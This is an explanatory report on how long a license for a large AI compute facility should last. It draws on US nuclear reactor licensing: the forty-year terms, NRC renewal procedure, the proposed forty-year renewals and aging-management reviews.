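# Forty-year reactor licenses and short-lived AI hardware: how long a compute facility license should last, and what should reopen it

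## What would a compute facility license cover, and does anything like it exist?

A compute facility license would be government permission to run a data center large enough to train or operate the most capable AI models. The United States has no such license, and the few people who have proposed one have written little about how long it should last. The country has long licensed nuclear power reactors, which are also large, costly and potentially dangerous, and writers who want tighter control of AI often base their proposals on nuclear institutions.

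An operating license is a regulator's permission to run a facility that would be illegal to run without it. The regulator examines the applicant before operation begins, attaches conditions, inspects, and can suspend or revoke the license if the holder breaks them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. The license authorizes an activity, so one machine may need more than one permission over its life. Deep Fission's *Site Announcement* describes the company's plan to build and run a pilot reactor under the authority of the Department of Energy, while applying to the NRC for the operating license that would let the same reactor enter commercial service.

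The license term is the period for which a license authorizes operation. When it ends, the holder must shut down unless the regulator renews the license. A reactor's first term can run for forty years, a limit that Congress chose on economic and antitrust grounds, and each renewal can add twenty. The term matters because the regulator must open a proceeding and justify itself to stop an operation mid-term, whereas the holder must apply and make the case for continuing once the term ends. Short terms give the regulator frequent chances to review the facility, while long ones let lenders and customers count on it staying open.

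A compute facility is a data center, or a group of linked ones, with enough accelerators to train or run frontier AI models. Accelerators are chips, such as GPUs and TPUs, built for the arithmetic that AI needs. The site also has substations and backup generators, a cooling plant, a fast internal network that lets thousands of chips work on a single computation, and software that schedules jobs, controls who may log in and keeps records. An operator can keep the building and its power supply through several generations of accelerators. Replacing the accelerators and servers with newer ones is called a refresh, and each refresh can increase the site's computing capacity.

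Rules for such sites usually measure them by peak capacity, the most arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) that the accelerators could perform at a stated numerical precision. If the chips are identical, a site's peak capacity is the number of chips times the peak rate of each. Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so 100,000 of them reach 10^20 FLOP/s. In 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise, each chip is about twice as fast, so about 50,000 reach the same total.

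### Why license the facility?

One reason to license compute facilities is that regulators can monitor hardware more easily than data or algorithms. Training a frontier model takes large clusters of chips and an enormous amount of computation, which has doubled roughly every six months for the past decade, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an unsigned proposal that seems from its references to date from about 2023, adds that only one party can hold a given chip at a time, whereas anyone can copy a dataset or a finished model. Counting the hardware also prevents developers from using undeclared chips to evade the rules about training. The proposal concedes that the danger lies in how people use the hardware, so it pairs the hardware license with one for training and another for release.

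There is also a security argument. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, points out that rules on deployment come too late for some harms, because a rival country could steal a model trained on a poorly secured cluster before anyone has applied to deploy it.

Nuclear control is an obvious precedent because it also depends on scarce physical inputs and sites that inspectors can visit. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes counterparts to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The unsigned proposal uses the phrase "critical mass" for a stock of more than 1,000 chips, and describes AI oversight as likely to be imperfect but worthwhile, as nonproliferation has been. These ideas come mostly from weapons control.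 A power-reactor license is closer to what a domestic regulator would need because it names an operator, covers a fixed site, requires approval before start-up and expires on a set date.

Opponents reply that licensing would stifle a fast-moving industry, and some say it would be unlawful. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington research and advocacy group, published a model bill that included permits for AI hardware. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an "outlandish, unprecedented, and abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", in a statement reproduced in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a blog commentary on the bill. (Prior restraint is the American legal term for blocking speech before publication.) A reader of the newsletter AI Snake Oil objected on economic grounds that licensing "will cripple small businesses and empower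 big tech companies". Smith thinks licensing may be an effective option but also worries that overbroad rules could entrench a handful of powerful firms or halt progress for no good reason.

The strength of the small-business complaint depends on the threshold. No small business owns 100,000 H100s, but a start-up or a university laboratory can own 100. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from ControlAI, an advocacy group that campaigns against superintelligence, would require a license for data centers above 10^17 FLOP/s, which is about the peak capacity of 100 H100s. It would also require a training license for models above 10^25 FLOP in total. A site just over the facility threshold would need more than three years at full peak capacity to reach that total, so the facility license would cover many sites that could not practically train the models it is meant to control.

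Delay is harder to dismiss, because its cost grows with each application an operator has to make. The CAIP bill gave review panels 60 days for each application and allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the capacity to meet that deadline. An operator waiting for permission to switch on new accelerators would be paying for idle hardware.

### Reporting duties and export authorizations

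The closest the federal government has come to regulating large domestic AI clusters was a reporting requirement. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, including its location and computing power. The requirement applied to clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second, in machines at one site joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. The network condition distinguishes a data center built for one huge training job from one whose servers run small, unrelated jobs.

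Covington & Burling's *Every Quarter, On the Quarter* (2024) describes reporting requirements that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control arm, proposed in September 2024. BIS proposed them under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president gather information from industry for national defense. The Future of Life Institute's *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended that BIS also keep a registry of large chip holdings, with standards for checking it that would grow stricter over time. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had finalized its rule.

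The order is no longer in force, but its two figures also appear in the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a now-defunct Senate bill of December 2024, and in a 2025 bill in the North Carolina General Assembly. Neither bill specifies a numerical precision, so the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold could be 50,000 or 100,000, depending on which precision the regulator uses. The Senate bill would have required very little of data center owners. They would have had to report the facility's location and the owner's name, but not its capacity, and the bill did not expressly require another report after a hardware refresh. The drafters did expect the technology to change, since the bill told the Secretary of Commerce to recommend any needed changes to the definition of a covered *model* at least every two years, but it set no such schedule for the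 data center threshold.

Export controls require licenses, but the licenses are for moving chips abroad. In 2024 BIS created a "validated end user" status for trusted foreign data centers, which let vetted operators receive controlled chips without a separate license for each shipment. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration built a much larger system on top of this. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes a worldwide license requirement for exporting advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models (the weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model). CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains that, for a middle tier of countries, companies could import and deploy more chips if they cut supply-chain ties with China and met strict compliance standards.

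The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, but it still uses export licensing case by case. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that in January 2026 BIS replaced a presumption of denial with individual review for license applications to send Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and that applicants must certify, among other things, that the sales would not materially delay American orders.

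These authorizations show that a government can vet a data center's owner, security and customers before the chips arrive. But they are a poor precedent for a facility license because they govern the supply of chips to sites abroad. An operator in Virginia that buys the same chips from an American supplier does not need one.

### What the published proposals say about duration

At least five published proposals would license AI hardware or its use in some form: those from CAIP, ControlAI and Smith, the unsigned proposal, and the essay *Keep the Future Human*. The essay argues for limits on training and running AI, enforced partly through the chips themselves.

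| Proposal | What needs permission | Stated term | What requires a new decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 bill | A specific collection of hardware for "high-concern" AI | None reported | A substantial change or addition to the hardware |
| ControlAI | Cloud providers and data centers above 10^17 FLOP/s | None | Not stated |
| Smith | High-performance data centers used for frontier training | None | Not stated |
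| *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* | Holding more than about 1,000 AI chips | None | Not stated |
| Keep the Future Human | A set quantity of training or model use | The quantity itself, in time or operations | Using up the quantity |

CAIP's bill comes closest to a facility license with a rule for hardware changes. It has separate permits for hardware, training, possession of model weights and deployment. According to *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, reviewers would score a hardware applicant on its plans for checking customers' identities, cybersecurity and preventing physical theft. The commentary mentions no expiry date for the permit, but the holder must apply again to "substantially change, add to or supplement" the hardware. Read literally, that would make most refreshes a new application, so the permit would last about as long as the chips. Much would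 then depend on the meaning of "substantially". Replacing failed boards presumably wouldn't require a new application and installing a new generation of accelerators would, but an operator who adds a few racks each month could argue either way.

The bill has other ways to revisit earlier decisions. The agency would review its thresholds for high-concern AI every year, and the president could suspend permits for up to a year in a declared emergency. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) has since rewritten the bill. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) bases permits on independent private audits and keeps hardware monitoring. The introduction gives no permit term and calls the bill ambitious compared with what Congress was discussing in mid-2025.

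ControlAI's compute license would require data centers to track their hardware and know their customers. The regulator could withdraw licenses from developers who broke its prohibitions, and a safety board would set the thresholds. Developers who build applications on a licensed model would get automatic approval unless they had significantly upgraded its capabilities, but ControlAI offers no similar rule for a data center that upgrades its chips. The group's larger plan, *A Narrow Path*, aims to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. That period applies to the whole policy rather than to individual licenses, and the plan's executive summary doesn't say how long a license should last.

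In Smith's example of facility licensing, Microsoft would need a license for the data centers where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need its own licenses to train and to deploy them. Smith wants developers to evaluate models at regular intervals during training but suggests no interval for reviewing the data center. Under the unsigned proposal, the license would certify that the chip holder has adequate cybersecurity and will report large training runs. The proposal says thresholds must change as hardware and algorithms improve, but it does not say what would happen to existing license holders when they change.

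Only *Keep the Future Human* ties permission to a fixed quantity. A controlling party would authorize a certain amount of training or model use, measured in time or operations, after which the user would need new permission. If the increments were small, re-licensing would be almost continuous, the opposite extreme from a reactor's forty years, and the controller could switch a model off by withholding the next authorization. Because this scheme covers only the use of chips, a regulator would still have to decide how often to examine the site's owner, guards or network.

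Four of the five proposals don't specify how long a license would last, and none specifies what a renewal would require. The drafters may have considered duration a detail for the agency to decide. CAIP's bill leaves larger matters to the agency, including most of the criteria for granting a permit.

### The US position in late 2026

No federal law requires an operator to get permission to run a data center because of its computing power. Local zoning, grid connection requirements and air permits for generators apply, but they do not depend on what the accelerators can do.

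The federal government's 2026 measures apply to AI models. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which tells national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The order also sets up a framework through which developers may volunteer unreleased models for government examination. Within weeks, the Commerce Department showed what compulsory power could back that framework when it required Anthropic to obtain licenses before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. According to the University of Surrey, Anthropic disabled the models because it could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice. The Center for American Progress calls the result an emerging system of de facto licensing that is voluntary in name only. Lawfare's October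 2026 article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, also describes it as de facto licensing. Separately, Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.

None of this licenses a facility. The government has leverage over the release of a particular model, but an operator can fill a new data hall with accelerators without asking permission from anyone involved in that process.

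State law and the bills before Congress also focus mainly on developers. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in amended form in March 2026, gives the state's financial regulator power to make and enforce rules for frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the act may conflict with a presidential order telling agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". A draft bill in Congress, analyzed in the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, would set a single federal baseline of transparency and accountability for frontier development. A license for the hardware itself would probably also have to come from Congress. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier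 AI Models* concludes that a full regime to track and license AI hardware, training and release would likely need substantial new legislation.

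## Why do reactor licenses last forty years, and how are they renewed?

Congress capped reactor licenses at forty years in 1954, in section 103 of the Atomic Energy Act, before any commercial power reactor was running in the United States. The NRC can issue shorter licenses, and under the same section a license "may be renewed upon the expiration" of its term.

The NRC has long maintained that the forty-year limit was set for antitrust and financial reasons, not as a safety judgment. Its first renewal rule, *Nuclear Power Plant License Renewal* (1991), states that the limit "was adopted for antitrust and financial reasons". According to the NRC, utilities took about forty years to pay off a power plant through customers' bills. The antitrust reason was to keep a utility from holding a license indefinitely, according to *25 US Nuclear Reactors Now Hold 80-Year Licenses* (2026), from the trade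 site Joule Post. Congress borrowed the idea of a fixed, renewable term from the Communications Act of 1934, under which radio stations held licenses for several years and could renew them if they had kept to their charters.

The Associated Press disputed this history in a June 2011 investigation, carried in The Gazette's *Finger pushing* (2011). Drawing on old records and interviews with engineers who had helped develop nuclear power, its reporters wrote, "Reactors were made to last only 40 years. Period." They accused regulators and industry of rewriting the past to justify longer operation.

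The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the NRC is explaining why Congress chose forty years, and the AP's engineers were describing what they built afterward. Once the law set a forty-year term, designers had a service life to work to. The NRC's *Reactor License Renewal Overview* acknowledges that engineers may have designed some parts of a plant for only forty years of service.

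The safety case for most plants includes calculations that assume forty years of service. To predict whether a pipe will crack from metal fatigue, engineers estimate how many times the plant will heat up and cool down. The steel of a reactor vessel grows more brittle as it absorbs neutrons, so they also estimate its lifetime neutron dose. Both totals depend on how long the plant runs. The NRC calls these calculations time-limited aging analyses, and an owner who wants to run a plant beyond forty years must identify and re-evaluate them.

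The same could happen with a compute facility license. If Congress chose a term to suit lenders, operators would probably plan equipment, contracts and security around it, and a later regulator might find the term hard to change even though Congress had not chosen it for safety.

### The steps of a renewal

The owner decides whether to apply for renewal, mostly based on whether the plant can make money for another two decades. Under Part 54, the NRC's renewal rule, the owner cannot apply more than twenty years before the current license expires. The NRC gave two reasons for that limit in 1995. A plant should have enough operating history to reveal its aging problems before the owner applies, and twenty years still leaves a utility time to plan a replacement if the NRC refuses.

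Under the timely-renewal rule, 10 CFR 2.109, if the owner files a sufficient application at least five years before the license expires, the old license stays in force until the NRC decides. An owner who files later risks having to shut the reactor down while waiting for a decision. In practice, the window to apply for a first renewal runs from year 20 to year 35 of the license.

Timely renewal can keep a reactor running for years past its original license term. The NRC's *Status of Initial License Renewal Applications and Industry Initiatives* lists the dates for every first renewal. The owner of Indian Point, north of New York City, applied in April 2007 and received its renewed licenses in September 2018. The original forty-year terms ended in 2013 and 2015, and the reactors kept running while the review continued.

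The NRC can also waive the five-year deadline. Pacific Gas and Electric withdrew its renewal application for Diablo Canyon, in California, in 2018, then reversed course in October 2022, too late to meet the deadline. The NRC granted an exemption in March 2023, and the company applied that November. *NRC approves St. Lucie SLRs*, in the American Nuclear Society's magazine Nuclear News, reports that the NRC approved the renewal in early April 2026.

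The rule is fair to operators, who can't control how fast a regulator works. But it also lets them keep operating past the expiry date while an application is pending, so an agency with a backlog may extend licenses for years without deciding anything. A short compute license would need a different deadline, because under a five-year rule the holder of a four-year license would have to apply for renewal a year before the license began.

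NRC staff first take about 45 days to check that an application is complete. If it is, they docket it (formally accept it for review) and start two reviews in parallel.

The safety review covers only the aging of long-lived parts, because the plant's existing requirements carry over. Staff compare the owner's inspection and maintenance programs with a generic catalog of programs the NRC has already judged adequate. An owner whose program matches the catalog has much less to prove. The NRC's *Status of Subsequent License Renewal Applications* describes a separate version of the catalog for second renewals, which cover years 60 to 80.

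The environmental review is also partly generic, because the NRC maintains one environmental impact statement for renewals in general and writes a supplement for each plant. Opponents have challenged this approach in court. Patel (2026), in *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*, reports that a federal appeals court sided with the NRC in July 2026.

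Members of the public can petition for a hearing after the NRC dockets a renewal application. The NRC does not have to hold one unless a petition succeeds, and a petitioner has to raise a specific dispute within the scope of renewal. That scope is narrow, so someone who thinks the plant's evacuation plan is poor will generally have to complain by another route.

Even so, challengers have won a significant victory. In February 2022 the Commission, the NRC's governing body, ruled that the 2013 generic environmental statement did not cover second renewals, although staff had been relying on it for them. The ruling affected six plants. *Relicensing U.S. commercial nuclear power stations*, by Beyond Nuclear, an antinuclear group whose appeals led to the ruling, says that the Commission rescinded extensions it had already approved and suspended the staff's reviews. The NRC published a corrected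 statement in August 2024. Its staff had missed the gap or thought it unimportant, and the NRC corrected it only because outsiders had a right to object.

The NRC issues the renewed license if staff find that the owner will manage aging adequately and the environmental review is complete. It almost always grants renewal. The AP found in 2011 that the agency had never rejected an application to extend an original license, and the NRC's January 2026 list of first renewals includes withdrawals but no denials.

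That record could mean that the review is too easy, that owners with weak plants don't apply, or that owners fix problems when the staff raise them. The list offers some support for the last two explanations, since several reactors closed despite having permission to continue. Kewaunee, in Wisconsin, received its renewed license in February 2011 and shut down in May 2013, before the extra twenty years had begun. Whatever the explanation, an owner who applies can expect to succeed, so a reactor's expiry date works mainly as a deadline for setting up a program to manage the plant's aging.

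### How many renewals, and how fast

The United States has 94 commercial reactors, and nearly all have had their licenses renewed at least once. The Department of Energy's *THE 80 CLUB* (2026) counts 25 reactors at 13 plants that had received a second renewal by June 2026, which lets them run for up to 80 years. The count was still 25 in late November, according to Joule Post. Sixteen of those second renewals were approved in the 18 months to June.

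Review times have varied widely. These examples use the NRC's dates for receiving an application and issuing the renewed license.

| Plant | Renewal | Application received | License issued | Months, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calvert Cliffs | First | April 1998 | March 2000 | 23 |
| Indian Point | First | April 2007 | September 2018 | 137 |
| Turkey Point | Second | January 2018 | December 2019 | 22 |
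| North Anna | Second | August 2020 | August 2024 | 48 |
| Oconee | Second | June 2021 | March 2025 | 46 |
| V.C. Summer | Second | August 2023 | June 2025 | 22 |
| H.B. Robinson | Second | April 2025 | April 2026 | 13 |
| Hatch | Second | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |

The 2022 ruling caused much of the delay at North Anna and Oconee. Before the recent changes, second renewals took about two and a half years on average, according to Nuclear News' *Hatch SLR approved by NRC in under 12 months* (2026).

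The 2026 reviews were much quicker. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025 to speed up nuclear licensing, set a 12-month target. The NRC (2026) called Robinson's renewal the fastest in its history, and the agency says both Robinson and Hatch met the target. The table shows 13 months for each because it counts from the date the application arrived, while the official count starts when the NRC accepts the application, some weeks later.

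Work on faster reviews had begun before the order. In December 2023 the Commission told staff to return to 18-month reviews. According to the NRC's *License Renewal Progress*, staff then matched the depth of review to the risk, reused findings from earlier reviews, reorganized their audits, and used artificial intelligence to streamline the written safety evaluation.

Much of this depends on experience. Robinson's reviewers could draw on a generic catalog and on more than two decades of renewals at similar plants. The first reviewers of compute facilities would have neither. The Center for AI Policy's bill would have allowed 60 days for a permit decision, and even the fastest reactor review took about six times that long.

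### Why each renewal adds only twenty years

The NRC set the twenty-year limit on license renewals in 1991; the Atomic Energy Act doesn't require it. The NRC's reason was different from the one behind the forty-year cap. It wanted "a useful opportunity to validate and reassess, if necessary," what engineers understood about aging. It also said it might revisit the limit once it had more experience and more confidence in operators' programs.

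So the forty-year license and twenty-year renewal combine a repayment period with a guess about how long technical knowledge stays current. The reasoning about knowledge is more useful for AI hardware. A regulator could estimate how soon its understanding of a compute facility is likely to go out of date without considering when the owner expects to pay off the building.

The twenty-year limit also suits the way the NRC issues renewals. A renewed license takes effect immediately and replaces the old one, so its term includes whatever time was left on the old license as well as the extension. The NRC calls this a "supersession" license. The longest possible case is an owner with a full twenty years remaining:

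20 years remaining + 20 years added = 40 years

That is exactly the statutory maximum. Because owners can't apply any earlier, no renewed license can exceed it.

For example, the NRC renewed the license of Calvert Cliffs Unit 1, in Maryland, on March 23, 2000, about 14 years and 4 months before the original license was due to expire on July 31, 2014. Adding twenty years to the remaining time produced a new license of about 34 years and 4 months, which is under the forty-year cap. Adding forty years would have produced a license of more than 54 years, which section 103 does not allow.

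A forty-year extension exceeds the cap if any time remains on the old license. The NRC could avoid this by waiting until the old license's last day to issue the new one, but no utility could plan on that basis.

The alternative is what the NRC calls a "tack-on" license. The agency approves it in advance, but it starts only when the old license ends. For Calvert Cliffs, such a license would have run from July 2014 to July 2054. The reactor would have been licensed for eighty years, under two licenses that each met the forty-year limit. The NRC considered this form in 1991 and noted that it might fit the statute better, given the phrase "upon the expiration".

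### The proposal for forty-year renewals

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to make that switch. Executive Order 14300 had directed the agency to reconsider how long renewed licenses last and to extend the period "as appropriate based on available technological and safety data". The proposal is a small part of *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a package of more than 550 pages. The change would raise the maximum renewal from twenty years to forty, using tack-on licenses, and let owners apply at any point in their current operating period. The timely-renewal rule would not change.

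The NRC cites its own experience as evidence. Most American reactors have now run past forty years under approved aging programs. The agency says its oversight has confirmed that operators find and fix aging problems in good time, and that it has found no fundamental gap in the understanding of aging that existing processes couldn't handle. It supports early filing by arguing that a young plant can learn from the rest of the fleet, and notes that it has already exempted several plants from the twenty-year restriction.

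This is good evidence about years 40 to 57 or so, but the proposal covers much later years too. Of the reactors still running, Nine Mile Point Unit 1 in New York was the first to pass forty years, in August 2009, so no operating American reactor has yet reached sixty, counting by license dates. Under the proposal, a plant now in its first renewal could apply to run for 100 years in total, and one already approved for 80 could eventually apply for 120. The NRC acknowledges that its guidance on aging covers only the first 80 years, and that applicants seeking to go beyond that would have to consider what is missing.

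Together, the two changes also lengthen the period a review must cover. At present, an owner can apply no earlier than year 20 and gain permission to run until year 60, so the review covers at most about forty years. Under the new rules, an owner could apply in year 5 and gain permission to run until year 80, when the main finding on aging would be about 75 years old.

Elsewhere in the same document, the NRC explains why owners shouldn't drop parts from the aging review just because those parts have been reliable so far. New forms of degradation may emerge, it says, and known ones may progress faster than expected. These sensible cautions are also reasons to keep a scheduled reassessment.

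The NRC replies that its oversight continues between renewals. Operators must keep reviewing new experience and improving their programs where needed, and inspectors can check that they do. The holder of a tack-on license would also have to keep it up to date before it took effect and account for parts installed after the review, since some could be more than forty years old by the time the license ended. The agency has not settled how to enforce improvements that an owner promises to make before the new license starts. It currently writes these promises into the renewed license, which is already in force, but a tack-on license would not be in force yet. The NRC asked the public for ideas on how to handle this.

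Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) reports that some people at an NRC meeting in August asked whether longer terms would mean longer reviews, undoing the recent gains in speed. Michele Sampson, an NRC deputy director, answered that the agency still intended to finish a review in a year if the application was good. Someone else asked why a small modular reactor, which may not last as long as a conventional one, should be able to get a forty-year renewal. Sampson said that an applicant might ask for less, and that the NRC would have to make safety findings to support whatever term it approved.

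A more basic objection is that longer renewals would mean fewer hearings. A reactor that runs for eighty years now goes through two renewals, and outsiders can contest each one. With a forty-year extension, it would go through only one. The 2022 ruling came out of second-renewal proceedings, which a plant that had gone straight from 40 to 80 years would never have had.

The NRC had not issued a final rule by early December 2026, so the twenty-year limit was still in force. The comment period closed on August 31, and Nuclear News reported in August that the NRC expected to finish in December. But the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which takes its dates from the NRC's website, gave an expected date of February 26, 2027 when last updated in September.

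### What the NRC can do before a license expires

The NRC can investigate problems at a reactor before its license expires, which makes the expiry date far less important. The agency keeps inspectors at every operating plant and sends special teams when something goes wrong. *NRC begins special inspection at Hope Creek* (Nuclear News, 2025) describes one such visit to a New Jersey reactor, 21 years before its license was due to expire in 2046. The inspectors were to publish their findings.

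The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* also allows licenses to be modified or revoked, and the NRC can order a plant to change its equipment or procedures, or to suspend operation. It has used these powers for reasons unrelated to aging. In March 1987, for example, it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed closed for about two years and has since received two license renewals.

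The NRC can also impose new requirements on plants that already hold licenses, but the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, gives operators some protection. A "backfit" is a change to a plant's design, equipment, procedures or organization that the NRC demands because it has adopted a new rule or a new interpretation of an old one. Before requiring one, the agency must normally show in a written analysis that the change would substantially increase the protection of public health and safety or the common defense and security, and that this increase justifies the cost.

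The NRC doesn't have to weigh costs when it is making an operator comply with existing requirements, or when a change is necessary for adequate protection of the public, the basic standard every plant must meet. It can also decide that adequate protection now requires more than it used to. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima accident in Japan, it used the adequate-protection exception to order American plants to prepare for a long loss of power and cooling at every reactor on a site. The order applied whether a plant's license had two years left or thirty.

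The backfit rule gives investors some assurance that requirements won't change arbitrarily, though a worthwhile improvement that is hard to quantify may fail its test. The NRC (1995) treated its revised renewal rule as outside the backfit rule. But renewal gives the agency only limited extra leverage over a reactor, because the owner has to prove little more than that the reactor's aging will be controlled.

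These powers largely explain why a forty-year license is tolerable, and the NRC relies on them when it argues for forty-year renewals. But they can change. Executive Order 14300 also told the agency to set "stringent thresholds" for requiring design changes once construction is under way, and the July package would apply new thresholds to operating plants that use certain pre-approved designs. A regulator that lengthens its licenses and also makes mid-term changes harder to order loses some control through each change. Likewise, a long term for a compute facility license is easier to defend if the regulator can act quickly during it, and a strict backfit rule would be an argument for a shorter term.

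## What does an aging-management review examine, and what does it leave out?

A reactor owner who wants a renewed license must show the NRC that aging will not stop the plant's important equipment from working during the added years. Under Part 54, the owner lists the equipment that matters to safety, identifies the parts that could deteriorate unnoticed, explains how workers will find and fix the damage, and redoes any calculation that assumed forty years of operation. The plant's other requirements remain in force.

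### Which equipment needs a review

Section 54.4 defines the systems in scope. It starts with safety-related equipment, which keeps coolant inside the reactor's pipes and vessel, shuts the reactor down, or limits radiation doses beyond the site. Other equipment is in scope if its failure could stop safety-related equipment from working. A water pipe above an emergency switchboard might qualify, because a leak could short out the board.

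The section also covers anything the owner relies on to meet five regulations listed in the NRC's *Reactor License Renewal Safety*. They deal with fire, electrical equipment that has to work in harsh conditions, a reactor that fails to shut down on demand, a total loss of AC power, and pressurized thermal shock. Pressurized thermal shock happens when cold emergency water hits the wall of a hot reactor vessel that is still under pressure, and the stress can crack the wall.

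Under the NRC's *Nuclear Power Plant License Renewal; Revisions* (1995), the notice that created the current version of the rule, owners do not have to consider hypothetical failures in which one system disables another if those failures are outside the plant's existing requirements and nobody has experienced them. Some commenters had feared that the review would otherwise spread to "second-, third-, or fourth-level support systems". The limit keeps the work manageable, but it also makes a renewal review unlikely to reveal a new kind of accident.

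The owner then goes through the systems in scope part by part. Section 54.21 (eCFR, *Contents of application*) requires an aging-management review for every part that is both passive and long-lived. A passive part does its job without moving or changing its configuration or properties. A part is long-lived if the owner does not replace it on a fixed schedule.

The section lists passive parts such as the reactor vessel, steam generators, piping, electrical cables and the containment building. It excludes motors, diesel generators, relays, batteries, transistors, circuit boards and power supplies, a list that would include much of a server. Batteries and transistors have no moving parts, but they count as active because their electrical properties change as they work.

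NRC staff check the owner's list mainly for omissions. They don't need to question extra items, because owners may review more than the rule requires.

### Why a pump's casing is in and its motor is out

A pump that injects cooling water in an emergency has a metal casing that holds the water under pressure. The casing needs an aging-management review because it doesn't move and the owner has no plan to replace it. The pump's motor, shaft and impeller (the spinning part that pushes the water) don't need one.

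The review leaves out moving parts because routine testing reveals most of their faults. Technicians start a pump every few months and measure its flow and vibration. A worn bearing makes the pump vibrate, and a failed motor won't start. But corrosion could thin the casing for years while the pump passed every test, until the metal leaked or broke. The NRC repeated this argument in its July 2026 proposal, writing that passive parts, such as the casing, generally lack easily monitored indicators of their condition.

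The Maintenance Rule, 10 CFR 50.65, covers active parts throughout the plant's life. It requires owners to monitor how well equipment performs and to correct problems. The NRC concluded in 1995 that such programs would work as well in year 50 as in year 30, so a special review at renewal would add little. That is sensible as long as the tests resemble a real emergency. A diesel generator that runs well in a one-hour test each month could still fail on the second day of a blackout.

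Parts that the owner replaces on schedule are excluded for a simpler reason. If workers change a rubber hose every ten years, the hose is never more than ten years old, however long the license lasts. The exclusion covers only parts with a set replacement interval or service life. A part that workers replace only when it looks worn could stay in place indefinitely, so it remains in the review if it is passive.

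### How an owner shows that aging is under control

For each part on the list, the owner identifies the material, its surroundings, the damage that could result and the program that will deal with it. For example, flowing water can thin the wall of a carbon steel pipe, so the program might include measuring the wall's thickness with ultrasound.

The NRC judges aging-management programs against ten elements. For the pipe, the owner would have to specify which sections the program covers, what inspectors measure and how often, how they track the trend, how thin the wall may get, and what workers must do if it gets thinner than that. The program also needs a way to confirm that repairs worked and to learn from failures at other plants. A program that matches the NRC's generic catalog gets an audit, while a new approach or an emerging problem gets a fuller technical review. The catalog is only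 "one acceptable way" to manage aging, and owners can propose others.

To grant the renewal, the NRC must find "reasonable assurance" that the plant will keep meeting its requirements. A summary of the aging programs then goes into the plant's final safety analysis report, the main document describing how the plant operates safely.

### Redoing the calculations that assumed forty years

A calculation counts as a time-limited aging analysis only if it covers the effects of aging on equipment in scope, uses an assumption tied to the current license term, and supports a safety conclusion about whether the equipment will work. It must also be part of the plant's official requirements, so a designer's private estimate of how long a part would last does not count.

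For each calculation, the owner can show that it still holds, extend it to the end of the new term, or show that a program will manage the aging. For the first option, suppose designers allowed for 500 cycles of heating up and cooling down, and a plant has used 150 in 35 years. At that rate it will have used about 257 by year 60, so the original fatigue analysis is still good.

The reactor vessel shows how these options work when the margin is smaller. The vessel is a thick steel pot that holds the nuclear fuel, and no American utility has ever replaced one. Neutrons from the fuel make the steel brittle by knocking its atoms out of place. Engineers track this with a reference temperature, roughly the point below which the steel could crack suddenly instead of stretching. This temperature rises as the neutron dose builds up, and if it gets too high, a pressurized thermal shock could break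 the vessel.

For pressurized-water reactors, 10 CFR 50.61 gives the formula:

reference temperature = starting value + safety margin + shift

shift = C × f^(0.28 − 0.10 log₁₀ f)

Here *f* is the neutron dose in units of 10^19 neutrons per square centimeter, and *C* depends on how much copper and nickel the steel contains. The limit is 270°F for plates and vertical welds in the vessel.

A hypothetical but plausible weld has a starting value of 30°F, a margin of 56°F and a *C* of 150°F. Its dose reaches 2 units after forty years and would reach 3 after sixty.

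| Case | Dose (*f*) | Shift | Reference temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 40 | 2.0 | 178°F | 264°F |
| Year 60, no changes | 3.0 | 194°F | 280°F |
| Year 60, neutron exposure halved from year 40 | 2.5 | 187°F | 273°F |
| Year 60, neutron exposure halved from year 30 | 2.25 | 183°F | 269°F |

The weld passes at year 40 but exceeds the limit when the calculation is extended to year 60. The owner could reduce the weld's exposure by moving older, less active fuel to the edge of the core. In this example, that keeps the weld within the limit if the owner starts at year 30, but not if the owner waits until year 40. An early review can therefore be useful even though it has less operating history to draw on.

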